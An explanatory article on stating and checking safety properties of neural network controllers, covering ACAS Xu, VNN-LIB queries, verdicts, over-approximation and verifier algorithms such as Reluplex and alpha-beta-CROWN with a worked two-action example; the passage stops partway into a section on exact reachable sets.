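# How safety properties of neural controllers are stated and judged pass or fail

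## What a safety property of a controller says

A neural controller is a trained neural network that selects a machine's next action. Its input describes the current situation, such as distances, angles and speeds, and its output is either a command or a score for each available action. Engineers have trained such controllers for boats, wheeled robots, cars and aircraft. Test runs show how a controller behaves only in the situations tried, not in the infinitely many in between. Neural network verification attempts to cover those as well, by proof. An engineer writes a safety property, which consists of a range of inputs and the outputs that must not occur for them. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that no input in the range produces a forbidden output, or to find one that does.

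The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit into three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, pointed out that simulations cannot prove the absence of faults in a continuous function. They wrote ten properties for the networks and checked them with their own verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still list the same ten among the benchmarks of the yearly verifier competition.

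### The controller as a function

After training, the network's weights no longer change, so a verifier can treat the controller as a mathematical function f that maps a list of numbers x to a list of numbers f(x). The network has layers of hidden units between its input and output. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs.

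A controller's output numbers may be continuous commands, which go to the machine unchanged. They may instead be scores, one per action, and the machine carries out the action with the best score. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained both kinds of controller for the same water-monitoring boat. The continuous version has two outputs, a velocity for each of the two motors. The scoring version has seven outputs, three for steering left, one for going straight ahead and three for steering right, and the boat carries out the action with the highest score.

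ACAS Xu chooses whichever of five actions has the lowest score. The actions are "clear of conflict" (no need to turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Choosing the lowest score rather than the highest is an arbitrary convention, but readers need to know it to interpret a property. For example, one of the ten ACAS Xu properties requires that clear of conflict never has the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This means only that clear of conflict must never rank as the worst of the five options, whereas the same wording would forbid the action in the boat example, where the highest score is chosen.

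### A region of inputs and a region of outputs

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives a definition that covers both kinds of controller. A property is a pair (X, Y), where the input region X is a set of inputs and the unsafe output region Y is a set of outputs. The controller f violates the property if f(x) is in Y for some x in X, and such an x is called a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds.

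The input region is usually a box, with one interval per input. For a head-on encounter, Katz and colleagues used distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (so the two aircraft fly in nearly opposite directions), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. The unsafe output region contains every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Another of their ten properties has a much larger box, which covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft. That is most of the network's possible inputs.

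Papers differ on whether a property's output region contains the safe outputs or the unsafe ones. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the safe zone, where the output has to land. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines the region, Y, as the unsafe outputs, but its example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead fills Y with the outputs that rank a turn above going forward, which are the safe ones. Taken literally, the example would count correct behaviour as a violation. Defining Y as the unsafe outputs has the practical advantage of matching the input files for competition verifiers.

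The term "safety property" also has an older meaning. In the theory of computer programs, since Leslie Lamport's work in the 1970s, it has meant a condition on whole executions that something bad never happens. An execution that breaks the condition does so at an identifiable step, and nothing the program does later can repair it. The pair (X, Y) concerns only a single evaluation of the controller and doesn't involve time or motion. Marzari and colleagues call such properties step-wise, as opposed to multi-step properties, which concern a controller's trajectories in its surroundings. If (X, Y) holds, then at no step of any execution does the controller produce an output in Y for an input in X, which is also a safety property in Lamport's sense. This does not by itself establish that the machine avoids a collision.

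### The forms of an output constraint

The simplest constraint bounds one output. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a network for adaptive cruise control that suggests an acceleration from the car's speed, its speed relative to the car in front, and the gap between them. When the car's speed is from 0 to 50, its relative speed from −50 to 50, and the gap from 0 to 150, the acceleration must lie between −3 and 1. The unsafe output region therefore has two parts, everything below −3 and everything above 1.

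Linear inequalities are more general. *Verification* (Wong, 2022), a set of course notes, states the requirement as cᵀf(x) ≥ 0 for all x in the input region, which is described by Ax ≤ b. The vector c holds one weight per output, so comparing two outputs means giving one the weight 1, the other −1, and the rest 0. The property holds exactly when the minimum of cᵀf(x) over the input region is not negative, so a verifier can look for that minimum.

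Some requirements relate the output to the input, which a fixed region Y cannot express directly. In one benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, a network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its output must stay within a band around a linear function of the aircraft's state. To work around the limits of the file format, the proposers added a connection that copies the network's inputs to its output layer, where a constraint can refer to them.

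For a controller that chooses actions by score, a safety property constrains the order of the scores. Typically, it requires that a certain action is never chosen, which is easy to state incorrectly when there are more than two actions. Suppose a robot takes the action with the highest score and must not drive forward. An output is unsafe if forward scores at least as high as left and at least as high as right, so it is safe if either left or right scores higher than forward. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) describes its requirement as "never select forward", but its formula is stricter and requires forward to score lower than every other action. With scores of 0.5 for forward, 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, the robot safely turns left, but the formula still registers a violation. The two requirements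 are equivalent only when there are two actions.

The ACAS Xu properties show how these pieces combine. The lowest score wins in every row.

| Requirement | Unsafe output region |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | Its score is above 1,500 |
| Clear of conflict never has the lowest score | It is no higher than any of the other four ("and") |
| Strong right always has the lowest score | At least one of the other four is lower ("or") |
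| Neither strong turn ever has the lowest score | Strong left is no higher than any other score, or strong right is |
| Weak left or clear of conflict has the lowest score | One of the other three is lower than both |

The competition's specifications allow an "or" of several "and" groups on both the outputs and the inputs. Katz and colleagues needed an "or" on the inputs to describe an aircraft that may be anywhere except roughly ahead, which means its bearing lies between 0.7 and π radians or between −π and −0.7.

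An "or" in the unsafe region adds work but no real difficulty, because a verifier can search the pieces one at a time, and the property holds if every search finds no unsafe output. An "or" in the requirement can't be split this way. For example, a network can satisfy the last row of the table by choosing weak left in half of the input region and clear of conflict in the other half. If that row were split into "weak left always wins" and "clear of conflict always wins", both would fail even though the network satisfies the original requirement.

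### Why verifiers search for a counterexample

A safety property holds if f(x) is outside Y for every x in X, and X usually has infinitely many points. Its negation is that f(x) is in Y for at least one x in X. One such x proves the negation, and anyone can confirm it by running the controller once on that input, so engineers give the verifier the negated property. The competition's organisers call its specification files "definitions of counterexamples".

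The terms for a verifier's answers come from satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of values meets a set of constraints. Katz and colleagues built their verifier as such a solver. The constraints are the network's equations, the input region and the unsafe output region. If the solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, the assignment it found contains a counterexample and the property is violated. If it returns "unsat", no counterexample exists and the property holds, which tends to confuse newcomers because the negative answer is the desired one.

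A third verdict, "undecided", applies when the tool runs out of time, crashes or cannot tell. A timeout doesn't show which of the other two verdicts is true. All three verdicts occurred with the ACAS Xu networks. For the bound of 1,500 on the clear-of-conflict score, the solver answered unsat on 41 networks and timed out on the other 4. It also timed out on the requirement that neither strong turn is ever chosen, which applied to one network and an almost unrestricted input region. For the last row of the table, the solver answered sat and returned an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

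Verifiers read the negated property from a text file, usually in the VNN-LIB format, and the network from a second file in ONNX, a format for trained models. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the format's newest version, includes a basic query in version 1.0. The query consists of assertions, and a counterexample has to satisfy all of them. Variables that begin with X stand for inputs, and those that begin with Y stand for outputs.

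### A controller small enough to check by hand

Take a vehicle with one sensor and two actions. The input d is the distance to an obstacle, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The controller has two hidden units and two scores:

```
h1 = ReLU(d)            h2 = ReLU(d - 0.25)
go = 2*h1 - 2*h2        turn = 0.9 - h1
```

The higher score wins, and a tie means go. Two properties share the input region d in [0, 0.5], where the obstacle is near:

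- **Property A:** the go score is at most 0.6. The unsafe output region is go > 0.6.
- **Property B:** turn beats go. Since a tie means go, the unsafe output region is go ≥ turn.

The distance d is never negative, so h1 = d and turn = 0.9 − d. The second unit is zero until d reaches 0.25 and equals d − 0.25 after that. As d goes from 0 to 0.25, go = 2d rises from 0 to 0.5. Beyond 0.25, go = 2d − 2(d − 0.25) = 0.5.

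| d | go | turn | action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | turn |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.65 | turn |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | go (tie) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | go |

Property A holds, because the go score never exceeds 0.5 anywhere in the region.

Checking property B means comparing go with turn on each of the two stretches. Up to d = 0.25, go is at least as large as turn only if 2d ≥ 0.9 − d, which requires d ≥ 0.3, so this stretch contains no counterexamples. From 0.25 onwards, go is at least as large as turn if 0.5 ≥ 0.9 − d, or d ≥ 0.4. The controller therefore violates property B, and the counterexamples are exactly the distances from 0.4 to 0.5. In Wong's formulation, the smallest value of turn − go over the region is −0.1, at d = 0.5.

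With X0 for d, Y0 for go and Y1 for turn, the query for property B reads:

```
; input region
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.5)))

; unsafe output region
(assert (>= Y0 Y1))
```

The correct answer is sat, and a solver might return d = 0.45, where go scores 0.5 and turn scores 0.45. For property A the last line becomes `(assert (> Y0 0.6))`, and the correct answer is unsat.

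## The view that one counterexample fails a property

Under the worst-case rule, the strictest standard for judging a controller, a single counterexample fails a property. The "for all" in the property is read literally, so one exception makes the claim false. The verdict doesn't depend on how many other inputs the controller handles safely, how well it performs on average, or how likely the bad input is to occur in operation.

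### From output ranges to solver queries

The rule is older than the current verifiers. A patent application from December 1999, listed in the Global Patent Index as *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), deals with neural networks in safety-critical software such as aircraft fuel gauging. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, so a known output at one input bounds the outputs at all nearby inputs. A later work on the technique, *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, describes the aim as verifying that "there is no combination of inputs that will generate an undesirable output".

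In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) wrote the rule as a formula and built a tool to check it. They define a network as safe if its output lies between two thresholds, l and h, for every possible input. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls their paper the seminal contribution to the field.

Pulina and Tacchella's test case shows why a worst-case check can be useful even when a network's typical error is small. A small network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. In all 141 training examples the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre, so the network's predictions should have stayed in that range too. Its typical error on unseen examples was 0.024 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella say most users would find very satisfactory. But their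 tool found joint angles for which the prediction was more than 0.55 metres from the centre, and the tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres. For one set of angles the network predicted 0.484 metres when the true position was 0.17 metres, an error 13 times the typical one.

Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) then turned to controllers. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, they used a satisfiability solver to check a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, though only over short periods. By 2017, Katz and colleagues were using satisfiability queries to check the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20. Their properties also went beyond output ranges and compared the scores of different actions, but one counterexample still failed a property.

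### Why a large sample is not enough

Supporters of the rule point out that any finite set of tests leaves gaps between the inputs tried. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) add in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that good results on a large sample may not carry over to new situations.

Even a large number of random tests can miss a small fault. Suppose a share p of the input region is unsafe, and engineers test n inputs drawn independently at random from the whole region. The probability that all n tests miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one input in a million is unsafe, 1.5 million tests miss it with a probability of about 22%. If one in ten million is unsafe, the probability is about 86%. The 1.5 million simulated encounters that Katz and colleagues judged insufficient were not independent draws, since each encounter passes through many related inputs, but they could miss a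 small fault for the same reason.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses the result that if n random inputs from a region are all safe, then with confidence 1 − Rⁿ at least a share R of the region is safe. For 1.5 million safe tests and 99% confidence, R is about 0.999997, so about three inputs in a million could still be unsafe.

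A controller that fails on very few inputs would be good enough for many purposes. Its low failure rate is much less reassuring if someone is trying to make it fail, because an adversary searches for the bad input instead of drawing inputs at random. Katz and colleagues treat resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input as a safety matter for this reason. A system that runs for long enough can also meet a bad input by chance, since a controller that decides once per second makes over 31 million decisions in a year. The potential harm matters as well. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) points out that one mistake can kill people in fields such as autonomous driving.

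Training tends to leave these rare faults in place. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examines a network trained to drive in a highway simulator. The verifier returned 14,917 separate regions of counterexamples. According to the paper, the network never learned to handle dangerous situations because they seldom came up during training. They would also be rare in tests that draw on the same simulator's usual starting conditions.

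The car study also shows that a proof can rule out crashes over a trip of any length, which a very low failure rate cannot do. The study derived the property so that, if it held, two cars on the highway would never crash. That conclusion depends on the controller choosing an acceptable action at every step. If the controller chooses an unacceptable action for even one input in the region, the argument fails at whichever step the car meets that input, and nothing in the proof limits how soon that happens.

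### What each verdict establishes

A verdict of "holds" does not cover inputs outside X, or dangerous outputs that the engineer left out of Y. For example, the two-action controller from the previous section always turns when the distance d is between 0 and 0.35, so property B holds on that region, but the controller drives towards the obstacle at d = 0.45.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) notes that a verdict of "violated" does not show how many inputs fail. There may be only one. If the region for property B runs from 0 to 0.4, the only counterexample is d = 0.4, where the two scores tie and the controller goes forward. Random tests would almost never hit that point, yet the verdict is the same as for a controller that goes forward everywhere. An engineer who considers the tie harmless has to change X or Y to get a different verdict.

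Counterexamples are also useful for repairing a network. Pulina and Tacchella added one troublesome input found by their tool, with its correct output, to the robot arm's training data. After retraining, they could prove a bound of ±0.4 metres, down from ±0.575. Ten networks retrained with a randomly chosen input instead had bounds between ±0.47 and ±0.6. Pulina and Tacchella warn that retraining can also undo a bound the tool had already proved.

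An "undecided" verdict often comes from a timeout, and a counterexample may still exist in the part of the region the solver has not ruled out. Some solvers, including the one used by Scheibler and colleagues, can also stop with a "candidate solution", a small box of values in which each constraint can be met separately, though perhaps not all at once. For example, y = x and y = x + 0.5 both have solutions with x and y between 0 and 1, but none in common.

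An undecided property can't count as a pass under the worst-case rule, which requires a proof. Counting it as a pass would also encourage the use of large networks and wide input regions, which verifiers are most likely to leave undecided. An undecided result isn't evidence of a fault either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition gave no points for an undecided result and that, when tools disagreed, a tool that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample.

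### How the outputs can lie against the unsafe region

A verifier can work out where all the outputs lie instead of searching for a single bad input. The reachable output set R(X) consists of every output the controller gives for inputs in X. It can lie entirely outside Y, partly inside it, or entirely inside it. Computing R(X) exactly often takes too much computation, so many tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all of R(X) and possibly more. The verdict depends on whether the tool has computed R(X) itself or an over-approximation.

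| Position of the set | Exact reachable set | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Apart from Y | Holds | Holds |
| Partly in Y | Violated | Undecided |
| Entirely inside Y | Violated, by every input | Violated, by every input |

The larger set contains every real output, so if it doesn't overlap Y, no real output is in Y, and if it lies entirely in Y, every real output is in Y. A partial overlap is inconclusive because the part in Y may consist only of points that the controller never produces.

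In the two-action controller, for example, the margin is the turn score minus the go score, and an output is unsafe when the margin is zero or less. A crude over-approximation bounds each hidden unit separately and then combines the bounds. Because it ignores that both units depend on the same distance d, it allows combinations of values that never occur.

| Distance d | Exact margin | Over-approximated margin | Verdict from the over-approximation | True verdict |
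|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.9 | 0.15 to 0.9 | Holds | Holds |
| 0 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.9 | −0.15 to 1.1 | Undecided | Holds |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.9 | −0.6 to 1.4 | Undecided | Violated |
| 0.49 to 0.5 | −0.1 to −0.09 | −0.12 to −0.07 | Violated | Violated |

In the two middle rows the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region in the same way, but the property holds in only one of them. Liu and colleagues warn that a solver may report "violated" in such a case even though the property holds. Pulina and Tacchella call the misleading points spurious counterexamples. Their tool ran each suspected counterexample through the real network and, if the output was safe, tried again with a finer approximation.

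### The conflicting definitions in the 2026 survey

The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation in two ways, which it presents as approaches to the same problem. In both, Y is the set of unsafe outputs. Definition 1 is the worst-case rule. Under Definition 2, a controller violates the property if and only if the whole over-approximated set R(X) lies inside Y.

Definitions 1 and 2 are not equivalent. The "if" in Definition 2 is correct, because the property is certainly violated when the whole set lies in Y, but the "only if" is wrong because it excludes every controller that fails on just part of the region. The two-action controller goes forward for a fifth of the distances between 0 and 0.5, which is a violation under Definition 1 but not under Definition 2. Under Definition 2, a less precise tool would also report fewer violations, because a coarser approximation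 produces a larger set, which is less likely to fit inside Y.

The survey's discussion improves on its formula by adding that bounds may be too coarse to certify or refute a property, in which case verifiers split the region into smaller pieces until they reach a conclusion. With splitting, the containment test finds many violations that it would miss on the whole region, as in the last row of the table above. It still can't find an isolated counterexample such as d = 0.4 in the region from 0 to 0.4, because every piece that includes more than that point also includes safe inputs.

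The survey's example of a robot facing an obstacle contains a separate error, noted earlier. It defines Y as the safe outputs when Y should contain the unsafe ones. With scores y₀, y₁ and y₂ for forward, left and right, the example defines Y as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, although its text correctly counts a choice of forward as the violation. Leaving ties aside, the unsafe outputs are those with y₀ > max(y₁, y₂).

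The next table applies the definitions to three robots. It uses the exact reachable set and counts "not violated" as "holds". "Printed Y" is the survey's formula, and "corrected Y" is the unsafe ordering.

| Robot's choice near the obstacle | Correct verdict | Definition 1, printed Y | Definition 2, corrected Y | Definition 2, printed Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns | Holds | Violated | Holds | Violated |
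| Turns for some inputs, goes forward for others | Violated | Violated | Holds | Holds |
| Always goes forward | Violated | Holds | Violated | Holds |

The printed Y alone swaps the verdicts of the two consistent robots, so the one that always drives at the obstacle passes. Definition 2 alone weakens the rule, so the inconsistent robot passes. When both are used, all three verdicts are wrong.

That complete reversal suggests that the survey may have combined a correct formula with the opposite meaning of Y. "R(X) lies inside Y" is the correct condition for a property to hold if Y stands for the safe outputs, which is how *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) and Liu and colleagues use it. Another possible source of the errors is the 2023 paper by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, which shares two authors with the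 survey. It correctly states that a property holds only if the reachable set and the unsafe set share no points, but it also uses containment in the unsafe set for a different task, finding the parts of a region where every input fails.

Such a mistake can produce a wrong verdict when an engineer copies the formula into a verifier's input file, where the output constraint has to describe a counterexample. With the printed Y, a solver returns "unsat", and hence "holds", for the robot that always drives into the obstacle. The engineer can catch the mistake before running the verifier by checking that an output known to be dangerous, such as scores of 0.9 for forward and 0.1 for each turn, satisfies the constraint. Here it doesn't, since 0.1 is not greater than 0.9.

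## How verifiers reach a verdict

Once an engineer has written the query correctly, a verifier has to determine whether any input satisfies it. The weighted sums in a network are easy to handle, because linear programming, a standard technique for systems of linear equations and inequalities, can deal with thousands of them. The ReLU units are harder because each one follows two rules. When the value entering it is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero, and when the value is positive, the unit is on and outputs that value unchanged. If the verifier knew which units were on, it could treat the whole network as a single linear function.

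A unit is unstable over an input region if it is on for some inputs and off for others, and stable if it stays on or stays off throughout the region. A network with n unstable units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. If all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network are unstable, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, far too many to check one by one.

The two-action controller has only one unstable unit, h2 = ReLU(d − 0.25), which switches on when the distance d exceeds 0.25. The other unit, h1, always equals d. Property A limits the go score, 2h1 − 2h2, to 0.6 for distances up to 0.5. The property holds, but some methods prove this much more easily than others.

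### Splitting units into on and off

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for ACAS Xu, extends simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programming. It gives each ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The search starts from an assignment that satisfies the network's linear equations but may put some variables outside their permitted ranges or give some units an output that doesn't match their input. The solver repairs the ranges first, then the mismatched units. One repair often breaks something else, so the solver repeats the process.

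The solver splits on a unit only after that unit has needed five repairs. The split creates two branches of the search, one with the unit off and one with it on. Many queries need few splits or none. In a small example from the paper, a network with two hidden units returns its input unchanged, and the query is whether any input between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The solver finds the solution 0.5 by repairs alone.

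After a split, the solver recalculates the possible ranges of the other variables, which often shows that further units must be on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to fix all the rest. The solver also traces contradictions to their cause, so if it has made eight nested splits and a contradiction follows from the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. Checking the bound on the clear-of-conflict score took about 37,000 splits per network on average, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns.

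For property A, the query asks for a distance from 0 to 0.5 with a go score above 0.6. Splitting on h2 gives two linear problems:

- **h2 off:** d is at most 0.25 and go = 2d, so go is at most 0.5.
- **h2 on:** d is at least 0.25 and go = 2d − 2(d − 0.25) = 0.5.

Neither branch allows a score above 0.6, so the answer is unsat and the property holds. For property B, which requires turn to beat go, the "off" branch also ends in a contradiction. The "on" branch has solutions such as d = 0.45, so the answer is sat and the property fails.

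The method returns "violated" when an assignment meets every constraint, and "holds" when every branch ends in a contradiction. It returns "undecided" only if time or memory runs out. Katz and colleagues proved the algorithm sound and complete. It is sound because no step discards a counterexample. A split leaves the counterexample in one of the two branches, and recalculating the ranges never excludes it. The algorithm is complete because the number of units is finite, and a branch in which every unit has a fixed state is an ordinary linear problem that simplex can solve. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used rounded numbers.

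General-purpose solvers did badly on the same networks. Katz and colleagues gave them eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The optimiser Gurobi quickly solved the three queries that didn't require it to split into cases, but ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Its successor, Marabou, released in 2019 by largely the same group, still searches by repairs and splits, but it also accepts other piecewise-linear functions and can divide a query among several processors. The group also extended the first four ACAS Xu properties to all 45 networks. The competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe does the same and pairs each of the other six properties with one network, for a total of 186 instances.

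### Why the problem is NP-complete

Even a verifier that searches cleverly will probably be slow on some ReLU networks, because Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any in the class. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be turned into a fast method for every problem in NP, and no such method is known.

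The proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

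y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three parts of a clause are 0, y = 0. If at least one is 1, y = 1, because the ReLU stops it from rising further. The network adds up the y values of all the clauses. The output is unsafe when this sum equals the number of clauses, so the counterexamples to the property are exactly the solutions of the formula.

This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but an input region is a box and also contains fractions. With every input at 0.5, every clause would count as true in any formula. Katz and colleagues therefore add a check for each variable x, requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. As printed, the check doesn't exclude 0.5, where the expression is zero. The theorem still holds because other checks work. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so requiring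 it to be at most zero allows only those two values.

The competition has a benchmark built on the same idea, with 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas. Its designer knows every correct answer in advance, so the benchmark can also be used to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. Four of the 2026 tools solved all 100.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of a given size, and actual queries vary enormously in difficulty. A wider input region tends to leave more units unstable, which can sharply increase solving time. Katz and colleagues tested whether an ACAS Xu network keeps the same best action for all inputs near a chosen one. For one input, Reluplex proved this within a distance of 0.01 in 6 seconds, but a distance of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and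 colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that produces harder queries by rewriting a network so that stable units become unstable while every output stays the same.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers and does no searching. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of each range that has a positive weight and the high end of each range that has a negative weight. It does the reverse for the highest value. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. One pass takes little more computation than running the network twice and produces a box certain to contain every output.

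For property A, h1 ranges from 0 to 0.5 and h2 from 0 to 0.25. The go score therefore lies between 2·0 − 2·0.25 = −0.5 and 2·0.5 − 2·0 = 1. Part of that range is above 0.6, so the verdict is undecided. These bounds come from the crude over-approximation in the previous section, which ignores the link between h1 and h2.

Smaller input regions give tighter bounds. After a split at d = 0.25, h2 is zero in the left half and the go score ranges from 0 to 0.5, so the property holds there. In the right half, the bounds are still 0 and 1. For a piece of width w in that half, the interval bounds on the go score are 0.5 − 2w and 0.5 + 2w. The upper bound is at most 0.6 only if w is at most 0.05, so the right half needs five pieces. A tool that can only cut pieces in half would need eight.

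| Distance d | Interval bounds on go | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | Holds |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Undecided |
| Each fifth of 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Holds |

Interval bounds are sound, since the box never leaves out a real output, but they aren't complete, and splitting the input region doesn't always fix this. Suppose property A had required a go score of at most 0.5, which the controller also satisfies. The upper bound on any piece of the right half is 0.5 + 2w, which is above 0.5 however narrow the piece is, so the tool would keep splitting forever. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into five gives 3,125 boxes.

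### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Intervals don't record how values depend on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe their tool α,β-CROWN, which keeps much of this information by bounding each value from above and below with linear functions of the input. Linear bounds stay linear through weighted sums, with no loss of precision, so only the unstable units introduce errors.

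Suppose the value z entering a unit can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The straight line from zero at z = l to u at z = u lies on or above the ReLU between those points. Any line αz, with a slope α from 0 to 1, lies on or below it. The tool replaces the units with these lines to get a linear lower bound aᵀx + b on F(x), the quantity that must stay positive. To minimize this linear bound over a box, the tool sets each input to the low end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the high end if it is negative. If the minimum is above zero, the property holds.

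The choice of slope matters a great deal, as property A shows. Since h2 enters the go score with a negative weight, an upper bound on go needs a lower bound on h2, namely h2 ≥ α(d − 0.25). This gives

go ≤ 2d − 2α(d − 0.25).

The right-hand side is largest at d = 0.5, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the property for the whole region without splitting. Any slope from 0.8 upwards would also prove it. The α in the tool's name refers to such slopes, which the tool adjusts automatically to tighten the bounds.

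If the bounds are still inconclusive, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits the problem, calculates new bounds for each part, discards the parts it has proved safe, and splits the others again. It can split the input box or, like Reluplex, split on a unit. The β in the tool's name refers to a technique for using the assumption that a unit is on or off when calculating the bounds. In the right half of the region for property A, h2 is on and equals d − 0.25, so the two terms in d cancel and the go score is exactly 0.5. Plain intervals needed five pieces to reach 0.6. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

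The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". To return "falsified", it must find an actual input that produces an unsafe output. Many verifiers search for one before attempting a proof, often using projected gradient descent. This method starts from some input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closer to the unsafe region, while keeping the input within the input region.

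For ReLU networks, splitting on units makes the method complete, because the problem is exactly linear once every unit's state is fixed. The tool also accepts smooth functions such as the sine. Splitting the input narrows the gap between these functions and their linear bounds but never closes it, so a property that holds with zero margin may stay undecided.

### Bounding the difference between two scores

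Property B holds if the turn score is always higher than the go score. A verifier could bound each score separately and report "holds" if the lowest possible turn score is above the highest possible go score. This test never reports "holds" for a false property, but it often fails to prove true ones, because the lowest turn score and the highest go score may occur on different inputs.

Adding 2d to both scores of the two-action controller does not change which score is higher, so the controller behaves as before. It still turns at every distance from 0 to 0.35. Over these distances, the go score now ranges from 0 to 1.2 and the turn score from 0.9 to 1.25. These ranges are exact but overlap, so tightening the separate bounds cannot prove that the controller always turns. The difference turn − go is always at least 0.05, which does prove it.

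To work with the difference, a verifier adds one more output to the network, with weight 1 on the turn score and −1 on the go score. In effect, this is the vector c in Wong's formulation. The 2d terms cancel before the tool calculates any bounds. What remains is

turn − go = 0.9 − 3h1 + 2h2,

and the linear bound with α = 1 is 0.9 − 3d + 2(d − 0.25) = 0.4 − d. Its minimum on the region is 0.05, so the property holds. Interval bounds on the same difference go down to −0.15 and leave the verdict undecided. The extra output removes what the two scores have in common, but the tool still needs bounds that keep track of d.

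With more than two actions, the number of score differences a verifier must check depends on the requirement. In ACAS Xu, the network chooses the action with the lowest score. To prove that it always chooses strong right, a verifier must show that each of the other four scores minus the strong-right score is positive. To prove that it never chooses clear of conflict, the verifier only has to show that some other action scores lower at every input, and this can be a different action in different parts of the input region. A tool that tried to prove that the same action scores lower over the whole region would fail on many networks that satisfy the requirement.

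### Exact reachable sets

A verifier can calculate the outputs exactly instead of bounding them. For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is linear, and a linear function turns a polytope (a shape with flat faces, such as a box) into another polytope. If the input set is a polytope, the reachable output set of a ReLU network is therefore a union of polytopes.

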